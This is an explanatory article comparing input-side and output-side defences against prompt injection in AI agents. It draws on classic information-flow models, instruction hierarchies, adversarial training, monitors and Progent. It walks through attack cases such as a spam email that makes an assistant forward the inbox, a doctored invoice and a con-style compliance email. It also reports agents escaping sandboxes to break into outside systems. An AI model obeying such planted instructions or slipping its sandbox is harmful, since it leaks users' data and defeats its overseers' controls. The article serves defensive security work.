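# Asymmetric risk between what an AI system reads and what it writes

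## What an AI system reads and writes, and how each can do harm

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, numbers and punctuation. The sequence of tokens it works from at any one time is called the context. In a plain chatbot, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any document the user has attached, and the output is an answer on a screen.

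Many products also give the model tools. The developer lists functions in the context, such as fetching a page, sending an email or deleting a file. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in its details. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A system that works through a task this way is usually called an AI agent. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

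An agent reads and writes in a loop, and things can go wrong at either step. It may read a web page that a thief wrote, or send the wrong file to the wrong person. People who build and oversee these systems disagree about which step carries more risk and where to focus limited checking effort.

### An email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, describes an assistant that reads new mail from anyone who writes to its user, searches the user's existing inbox for background, and sends replies in the user's name.

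A spam message arrives with a line telling the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the sender. When the user later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the mail software fetches the new messages, including the spam, and places their text in the context. If the model treats the spammer's line as an order, it then writes a tool call that sends the private mail out. This can happen without the user doing anything unusual or the attacker logging in to anything. The user may not be able to see the order. In a similar example from UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, the attacker's text is in a part of the message that the mail program never displays, so the user sees only a delivery notice.

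The spam message is untrusted input, which is any content the system reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered. The line inside it is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in content an AI system reads and meant to make it do something its user did not ask for. In security engineering, a source is a place where an attacker can influence the system, in this case the incoming mail. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous when an attacker influences it, such as sending data or changing a record. Here the sink is the send function, and the result is exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker.

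### One stream of tokens

An AI system that reads a spam message can follow instructions hidden in it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups this problem with older faults in which commands and data travel through one channel with no firm boundary between them. The best-known example is SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database query and the database runs some of that text as a command. Programmers solved this by fixing the command first and adding the visitor's text afterwards, in a slot that the database never interprets as a command.

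That fix depends on SQL's grammar, which separates commands from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions written in it. The user's request for a summary and the spammer's request to forward the inbox both reach the model as what UT Austin calls "the same kind of tokens". Developers can mark the source of each part of the context and train the model to rank the sources, which lowers the chance that an injection works. But Narisetty and colleagues, citing measurements by other researchers, report that neither prompting nor further training reliably gives current models a usable separation between instructions and data.

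At first, researchers mostly worried about users typing hostile prompts, which is direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for the case where an attacker has no access to the model and plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it. They showed such attacks against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they built on GPT-4. An attacker can push a poisoned page up the search rankings, hide text on a page that the user asks a browser assistant to summarise, put it in a code package that programmers import, or send it by email. An attacker can also hide it in text that the user copies from a website into the chat, so even the user's own turn is less trustworthy than it looks.

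Untrusted input can do harm even when it contains no instructions. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent whose user asks it on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and save the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has changed the bank account on the invoice, so the money goes to the attacker even though the user requested every step the agent took. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would miss this attack because the invoice contains none.

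### Four channels

Email is one example of tool use. AI systems also read and write through retrieval (fetching documents or stored notes to help with an answer), training data, and messages to other agents.

| Channel | A harm from reading | A harm from writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A line in a spam message redirects the assistant | The assistant forwards private mail to a stranger |
| Retrieval | A planted web page slants the summary a user receives | The assistant saves an attacker's text in a memory that other applications use |
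| Training data | A model picks up the biases of the web text it learns from | A model's false statements go online, and a later model learns from them |
| Messages between agents | An agent treats a hijacked agent's message as an order | An agent passes an injected instruction on to the agents it works with |

What one AI system writes, another may read. Greshake and colleagues describe an email that would spread like a computer worm. It contains instructions for the assistant that reads it to send copies to other people, whose assistants read it in turn. They also mention search chatbots that cited one another's misinformation, with no attacker involved. Input and output are easy enough to tell apart for a single assistant, but when assistants read each other's output, a check on what one writes may be the only protection for the next.

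An AI system can do harm when it writes, even if nothing it has read is hostile. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent can carry out a harmless request in a way the user never intended. For example, an assistant that misunderstands "clear out my old mail" can delete many messages the user wanted to keep.

### Two rule sets from the 1970s

These examples involve two properties, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that private data does not reach people who are not allowed to see it. Integrity means that untrusted content does not shape decisions or data that must be trustworthy. Work for the US Air Force in the 1970s shows that each property depends on both reading and writing, even though a leak looks like a problem of writing and an injection like a problem of reading.

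D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, wrote rules for computers that held military secrets. In their model, every file and every running program has a secrecy level. A program may not read files above its own level ("no read up") or write to files below it ("no write down").

The writing rule is less obvious than the reading rule. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains it with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can open it. A reading rule alone does not prevent this, because Dick is entitled to read the file. If Tom and Dick are cleared for secrets and Harry is not, the writing rule prevents it, because an editor that has opened a secret file cannot then create one that Harry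 may read. Sandhu adds that the writing rule applies to programs and not people, because a person who knows secrets can be trusted to write a harmless memo, while a program may contain hidden instructions. An email assistant with spam in its context is much like Harry's editor, except that its hidden instructions arrived with the data.

Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, reversed the scheme to protect trustworthiness. The levels in his version rank files and programs by how far people can rely on them. A program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. The writing rule prevents direct sabotage, which Biba compared to an assault with a knife, and the reading rule prevents indirect sabotage, which he compared to poison in someone's food.

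With S for secrecy level and T for trust level, the rules for a program p and a file f are these:

| | p may read f only if | p may write to f only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | S(p) ≥ S(f) | S(p) ≤ S(f) |
| Biba | T(p) ≤ T(f) | T(p) ≥ T(f) |

A short proof in Biba's report shows that the reading and writing rules together prevent information from moving from a less trusted file to a more trusted one. Suppose a program p reads file 1 and then writes to file 2. The reading rule gives T(p) ≤ T(file 1) and the writing rule gives T(file 2) ≤ T(p), so T(file 2) ≤ T(file 1). The same holds at every further step, however long the route. The proof needs both inequalities. The argument for secrets is the same with the signs reversed. Sandhu points out that the two models are not fundamentally different, because each lets information flow in one direction only, and which end counts as "up" is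 a convention.

Biba also examined looser versions. One lets programs read anything and restricts only what they write to. It is far more flexible, but each program has to judge whether what it has read is sound, which language models do unreliably. Another version also lets programs read anything, but lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Biba found its behaviour "rather disagreeable", because halfway through a job a program can lock itself out of files it needs.

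An email assistant can protect both the privacy of the user's inbox and the trustworthiness of the user's calendar by limiting either what it reads or what it writes. To keep the inbox private from strangers, it can either not read the inbox or not write to strangers after reading it. Mail from strangers is untrustworthy, so to protect the calendar, the assistant can either leave that mail unread or not change the calendar after reading it. Meta's remedies for the spam attack also include limits on both reading and writing. The assistant can receive mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

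Strict rules would also forbid much of what makes the assistant useful. *Security Policy Models*, a set of lecture slides from Temple University, gives the example of a teacher with a high clearance who writes a paper for students with a low one. The Bell-LaPadula rules block this, so real systems need a way to make exceptions. Any reply to a stranger that draws on the inbox needs the same kind of exception. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, allowed one for a trustworthy program, but only after someone had demonstrated that it would not pass secrets to a lower level. An assistant that a spam message can redirect does not meet that standard. Some recent designs instead attach similar security labels to an agent's data and check them before the agent acts.

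### Three meanings of "asymmetric risk"

Someone who calls the reading side or the writing side riskier may be talking about frequency, severity or ease of checking.

Frequency is how often each side is attacked or fails. For the email assistant, reading looks worse, at least for attacks, because anyone who knows the user's address can attempt one, while the assistant has only a few sinks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack reaches its goal. The choice between the two makes a large difference. If attempts are independent, an attack that works on one attempt in a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. It also matters whether testers used a fixed list of attacks or an adaptive attack, which they revise based on how the defence responds.

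Severity is how bad the result is. Writing looks worse than reading on this measure, because reading a hostile email changes nothing outside the system until the assistant answers, acts or stores something. A programmer can reverse an edit to a file, but in the words of UT Austin's slides, "disclosure has no undo". But how much a write can disclose depends on what the system could read beforehand. Biba also thought tampering could matter more than disclosure, and gave the example of a database of transport routes that many people may consult but whose accuracy is vital in a national emergency.

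Ease of checking is how easily a person or a program can tell a bad item from a good one. Hostile text in what the system reads can be invisible on the page, encoded, or hidden in an image. A tool call seems easier to check because it has fixed fields, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare the recipient of an email with a list of approved addresses. But the call that pays the doctored invoice also has valid fields, and nothing in it shows that the account belongs to a thief. Human reviewers will not catch it either if they approve requests without reading them.

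A view can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Most attacks may well come in through what a system reads, but that doesn't mean reading is the best place to catch them. Even if irreversible harm happens at the sinks, a reviewer there may not recognise the harmful call.

There are three competing views on where to focus defences. The first is to use input-side controls, which filter what the system reads, restrict its sources, or train the model to resist instructions in the input, to stop attacks from taking hold. The second is to use output-side controls, which check, limit, block or require approval for what the system writes or does, on the assumption that some attacks will get in and some errors need no attacker. The third is to control the path between inputs and outputs with information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks any action whose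 labels break a fixed rule, even if no one has recognised the input as hostile or the action as harmful.

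## The case for guarding what the system reads

Supporters of input-side controls want to stop an attack before the model acts on it. Their case has five premises, some stronger than others.

### The argument

A stranger who wants to misuse an email assistant has to get some text in front of it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report on the company's Gemini models, assume an attacker who cannot change the user's request and does not know what private data the assistant will hold. In slightly simplified form, they write the model's output as

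y = M(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)

where M is the model, x_user is the user's request, d_priv is private data and x_adv is the planted text. The attacker chooses only x_adv, so a system that reliably removed or ignored it would leave the attacker with no influence over y. This holds only for outside attackers, since an assistant's own mistakes need no x_adv.

Planted text also stays in the context, where it can affect every later step. Once the model follows it, anything the model writes may serve the attacker, including its account of what it is doing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from this reviewer because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic still warns that an injection that hijacks the agent might also get past the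 reviewer. Hijacking is a strong reason to distrust the agent's explanations, but a weaker reason to distrust a reviewer that looks only at the user's request and the agent's commands.

An attacker can also use one planted text against many systems. They can tune it on invented conversations and secrets until it works almost regardless of what the user asks, then send it to thousands of people. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on an automated search that found a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Once a defender recognises such a text, one filter update can block it everywhere, even if different assistants would have used different tools to carry out the attack.

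An injection can do harm through the assistant's answer alone. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an injection can aim at any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. For example, a product page might tell an assistant to leave out customer complaints, and the user would get a glowing summary. The assistant would have made no suspicious tool call, so a check on actions would catch nothing. Someone checking the summary would have to read the original page to notice what was missing.

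Finally, a filter on incoming text can work without asking people anything, whereas checks on actions interrupt them. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that many stop paying close attention. Most of the requests may well be fine, so the acceptance rate alone does not prove carelessness.

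### Ranking instructions by origin

One way to make a model ignore planted instructions is to teach it which sources take priority. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed such a ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. OpenAI's current version puts its own system message first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and tool results last.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a way of narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the sources in order of rank, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy source i. Then:

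- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none is

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's request is disregarded.

Taken literally, this rule would not stop the spam message from the previous section. The user wants a summary and the spammer wants a copy of the inbox. The assistant can do both, so the instructions don't conflict unless the system message or the developer has forbidden forwarding. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels, with data and tool results at the bottom, and it also has the model follow both instructions when they are compatible. To block the spam, tool results must have no power to set tasks, which is stricter than giving them a low rank.

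*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) comes closer to that condition. Its method trains models to treat a high-priority instruction as a function and a low-priority one as the data it works on. If a developer asks for a French translation and the message to translate reads "write a poem", the model should translate those three words.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks that are easy apart from the conflict between instructions. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a low-ranking message, and a short program that checks the answer. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails fills in the blank. It proposes a message, tests whether the message makes the current GPT-5-Mini break the high-ranking instruction, and revises it within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final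 version several times, the program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, a method called reinforcement learning.

A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, the average helpfulness score dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

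With the full set, GPT-5-Mini resisted all of the attacks in an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection, up from 44%. That is encouraging because the training tasks were about things like PINs, banned words and output formats. Paid human attackers, who could revise their messages, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The training slightly reduced ordinary quality. In comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini won 66% of chats, down from 71%.

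The ranking also depends on correct labels. The software around the model marks where each piece of text came from, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that text with a privileged label gains the influence that training gave that label. If a user unknowingly copies an instruction from a website into the chat, the instruction gets the user's label.

### Training against an automated attacker

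Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People do it slowly, so developers have built programs to automate it. They also train models on the attacks that work, which is called adversarial training.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. The researchers first created varied conversations with different tools, histories and private data. They then ran automated attacks to find planted texts that made the model leak the data. For each successful attack, they generated a safe response by adding a warning after the untrusted text, and kept only responses that carried out the user's request and not the planted instructions. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

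Shi and colleagues measured the attack success rate as the share of test conversations in which a planted text extracted a passport number. The rate averaged 89% for Gemini 2.0 and 42% for Gemini 2.5 across two tools and three attack methods, although the two models also differed in other ways. Gemini 2.5's worst result was still 94.6%, with a calendar tool that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

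Those figures date from May 2025, and developers have since trained against much stronger attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, GPT-Red, that learns at the same time as its targets, a method called self-play. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls one piece of content, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. It is rewarded if its attack succeeds, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they gain nothing by giving up whenever a page looks odd. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate training material for its GPT-5.6 models.

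In a copy of an earlier red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability. This is a large improvement, but it was measured against the same attacker that supplied the training material. For indirect injections, OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several tests with browsers and developer tools. Even if each attempt has only a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

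### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

In an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training on a larger collection of successful attacks usually did not produce a safer agent than training on a smaller one. Zorz (2026) reported on the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article for the news site Help Net Security.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and found 4,282. PISmith also found more on Llama-8B, though the gap was much smaller.

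They then trained each model on each collection twice, once with reinforcement learning and once with imitation, in which the model learns to act on a poisoned page as it had acted on the clean version. They tested all the trained models on 40 tasks from a different set, using three attacks that neither tool had produced. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

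| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The others are one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks already worked against an untrained Qwen3-4B. Because the table compares two training sets, it does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

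He and colleagues think the attack tools got stuck on a few tricks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the results may see thousands of versions of the same few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

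To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the attacks by technique and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques in each collection accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers then built their own tool, which earns an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. Its score reached about 0.6. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, at 8,299 attacks, yet the agents trained on it were the safest. Attacks hijacked 8 of 40 tasks after reinforcement learning and 1 of 40 after imitation. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because a language model did the scoring without a check against human judgement, and the collections differed in other ways.

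*AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier tools for generating injections aimed for success and did not explicitly aim for variety. OpenAI had already observed that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies. RL-Hammer and PISmith both attacked a fixed model, so a trick that worked once kept working. Self-play should reduce that problem, but OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red gives no measure of how varied its attacks were.

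### Screening text and limiting its origin

A developer can also put a separate program, called a classifier, between the tools and the model. Anthropic does this in Claude Code. After a tool runs, the classifier scans the result, which may be a file, a web page or the output of a command. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent receives it with a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

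Other classifiers throw the suspicious text away, which is safer if the text is useless but a problem if the user needs it. He et al. tested one of these, PromptGuard, on Qwen3-4B with an attack that imitates the markers between turns of a conversation. PromptGuard cut the attack's success rate from 46% of test cases to 0.2%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16% of cases, compared with 32% without a defence. An attack that used details of the agent's tools still hijacked the agent in 31% of cases despite PromptGuard.

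The strictest option is to admit only content from known authors, as when Meta's email assistant accepts mail only from trusted senders. The system then doesn't have to judge a message's wording, but an assistant that ignores strangers cannot answer a new customer, and an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account.

A program can apply a similar rule at a later stage. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that compiles lists of academic papers and may write only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP gives it a "trusted" type, which the agent cannot create itself, and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. If the agent writes a program that tries to save a made-up entry, the program fails a check before it runs. The agent can still read text from elsewhere,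 so this design belongs partly to the view that safeguards should control the path from reading to writing.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

The main objection to input-side controls is that hostile text can take endless forms. Shi and colleagues acknowledge, of their own method, that listing every possible attack is intractable, that training's protection against unknown attacks can't be quantified, and that developers should never rely on training alone. Classifiers have the same problem, since an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes.

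Defenders of the input side can reply that a model does not need to know every attack. If it learns that a web page has no authority to give orders, it can ignore an order on a web page whatever the wording. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models work this way. They put identical passages under different source labels and trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label. The classifiers mostly identified it as user text, which suggests that the models were judging origin by style more than by label. Because an attacker controls the style, these models could not reliably ignore orders on a web page regardless of wording, as the reply assumes they can.

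Training may be able to make models resist instructions injected into what they read. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, ran models on the same task with and without an injection. They then trained each model so that its internal activity just before answering was the same with the injection as without it. With only 500 simple injections as training examples, attack success fell to nearly zero on three of five models in tests that included unfamiliar attack formats. Results were more mixed against attackers that had trained on the defended models, and the defence largely failed on one model. The tests also covered only single answers, without tool use.

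Even a model that always knew where its text came from would need a rule for using that text, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the setup steps in a software package. To apply such a rule, He and colleagues trained their agent to check that every tool call serves a goal the user has authorised, and to let outside text supply details for that goal but never a new goal. The spam message fails this check because the user never asked the assistant to forward the inbox. The doctored invoice from the previous section passes, because the user did ask for the payment and the invoice only supplies the account number.

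## The case for guarding what the system writes and does

Supporters of output-side controls expect some hostile text to reach the model and some of it to work, so they try to limit what a fooled model can do. An email assistant that cannot send mail to strangers cannot forward the inbox to a spammer, however persuasive the spammer's message is.

### A worker who will be lied to

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, for example by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived. The employer sets rules but expects some lies to succeed, so its software also limits how much a customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and to build those.

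OpenAI makes this comparison because attacks have changed. Early injections were often blunt commands, which newer models are better at ignoring. The most effective ones now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an attack email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among some ordinary tasks, it told the reader's assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", and said the assistant was fully authorised to do so. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

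OpenAI says, without giving figures, that classifiers that screen incoming text do not usually catch attacks this well developed. A classifier cannot check whether the meeting took place or the compliance system exists, so spotting the attack is as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because training leads the agent to refuse. Its products supplement this training with an output-side check called Safe Url, which acts as a backstop when the agent is about to send private information out.

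David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts less faith in training. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix a language model, because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to rely more on conventional software that constrains actions than on keeping hostile text out. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

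### Why actions may be easier to control

The argument starts from the claim that planted text does no harm until the system acts on it. In the words of an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, "the injection isn't the breach; the action is." This is true of payments, deletions and leaks, but less so of misleading answers, such as the product summary that leaves out customer complaints. Lynch and Harang (2025), two security specialists at the chip company NVIDIA, concede this in their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*. They advise developers to accept some risk of misinformation, reduce it with citations and user education, and look for the remaining risk mostly in the tools.

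There are also far fewer dangerous actions than hostile phrasings, and a rule can check definitively whether a bank transfer exceeds a limit. An assistant with twenty tools might have only four that can move money, send data or delete records. The advantage shrinks if one of those tools runs arbitrary code, because that tool alone can do almost anything.

Persuasive text also has no effect on a fixed rule. The restructuring email might convince a model that the compliance system is genuine, but code that compares an address with an approved list would still give the same result. For this reason, O'Reilly insists that the check be ordinary code, not a second language model, which could be fooled in the same way. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code is a language model, so it lacks this protection.

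Finally, a check on actions works regardless of why the system takes them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies the same rules whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model's error or its misaligned goals. A limit on refunds would also block an excessive refund caused by an agent misplacing a decimal point, which a filter on incoming text could not do.

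### How the checks work

The central mechanism is a reference monitor, a program that checks every request against a fixed policy and allows or refuses it. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues list its three requirements: every request must pass through it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and the tools. It reads the name and arguments (the filled-in details) of each tool call, and the tool runs only if the policy permits the call. The calls must be structured, because if the agent wrote "please pay the Acme invoice", another language model would have to interpret the sentence.

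The policy can set rules for each tool. In an example from O'Reilly, a purchasing agent may approve invoices only from registered suppliers and only up to $50,000, and it needs a person's approval above $10,000. If the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, the monitor discards the request before it reaches the payment system.

Those rules alone would not stop the doctored invoice described earlier, which names a real supplier and asks for a normal sum. O'Reilly proposes checking the payment against the company's own records rather than the incoming document's claims. A monitor that compared the bank account with the one on file would block the payment, as long as the details on file did not come from the doctored invoice.

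A developer can also remove tools and permissions that a task does not need, a principle called least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, a company's agent installs software updates and has permission to write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which it could not have done with write access only to the folders that updates need.

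David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, which would stop the spam attack. But as in Biba's similar scheme, the assistant could lose access to something it needs, such as the calendar when the stranger proposes a meeting.

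The monitor can ask the user to confirm actions that are serious but sometimes necessary, though this helps only if the user reads the request. Permission to run a program does not limit what the program then does, so developers run code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 recommends sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with network connections denied by default where possible. The NCSC also warned that agents might find weaknesses in these controls and escape.

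*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes internal tests in which OpenAI ran agents with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service that fetched software packages. They used that service to make internet requests and pass messages between sandboxes, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. The controls covered the agents' own connections but not the requests that the package service made for them, so the sandbox failed the requirement that every request pass through the monitor.

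### A refund limit in numbers

Suppose that a shop's refund agent receives 1,000 hostile messages and that 2% of them succeed. That gives 20 improper refunds. If the payment software limits each refund to $50, the shop loses at most $1,000. In general,

loss ≤ N × p × c

where N is the number of hostile messages, p is the share that succeed and c is the limit on each refund. The table compares the limit with an input filter that stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It assumes that without a limit, the agent could refund an order of up to $2,000. All the figures are invented.

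| Controls | Successful attacks | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $40,000 |
| Input filter only | 2 | $4,000 |
| $50 limit only | 20 | $1,000 |
| Both | 2 | $100 |

The limit does better than the filter here only because of the figures chosen. A filter that stopped 99% of successful attacks would beat it. More importantly, the shop sets c but has to estimate p, and attackers can raise p by changing their methods. Even if all 1,000 messages succeeded, the $50 limit would hold the loss to $50,000. Without it, the loss could reach $2 million.

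Attackers also control N. If they send 100,000 messages and 2% succeed, the loss can reach $100,000 despite the limit on each refund. The shop could also limit total refunds to $500 a day, however many messages arrive, but an attacker could then use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting for their money. A person would have to approve larger legitimate refunds in any case. The calculation also works only for harms that can be limited by amount, such as a refund capped at $50. One email containing the shop's customer database may be enough to do all the damage.

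### Progent

A refund limit suits an agent with one job, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes these permissions as rules. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once it has found the name, the rules narrow so that it can post only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the agent obeys,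 the call fails because no rule allows it to send email.

The difficulty is that a planted instruction might also persuade the rule-writing model to add a permission. Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so an attacker cannot talk it into a wrong answer. The set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but never grow without approval.

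The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel and banking tasks while reading planted instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% of test cases to 1.0%, and the agent stayed about as useful. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

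To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every request for new permissions. The rule that permissions cannot grow without approval therefore gave no protection in these tests, and the results depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to zero, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options.

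Progent also helped a model that already resisted most of the attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, which supports using training and output-side checks together.

### Tests by other researchers

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% of test cases to 4.2%. They then tried an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, to get the rule-writing model to permit it. This attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, a lower rate than the standard attack.

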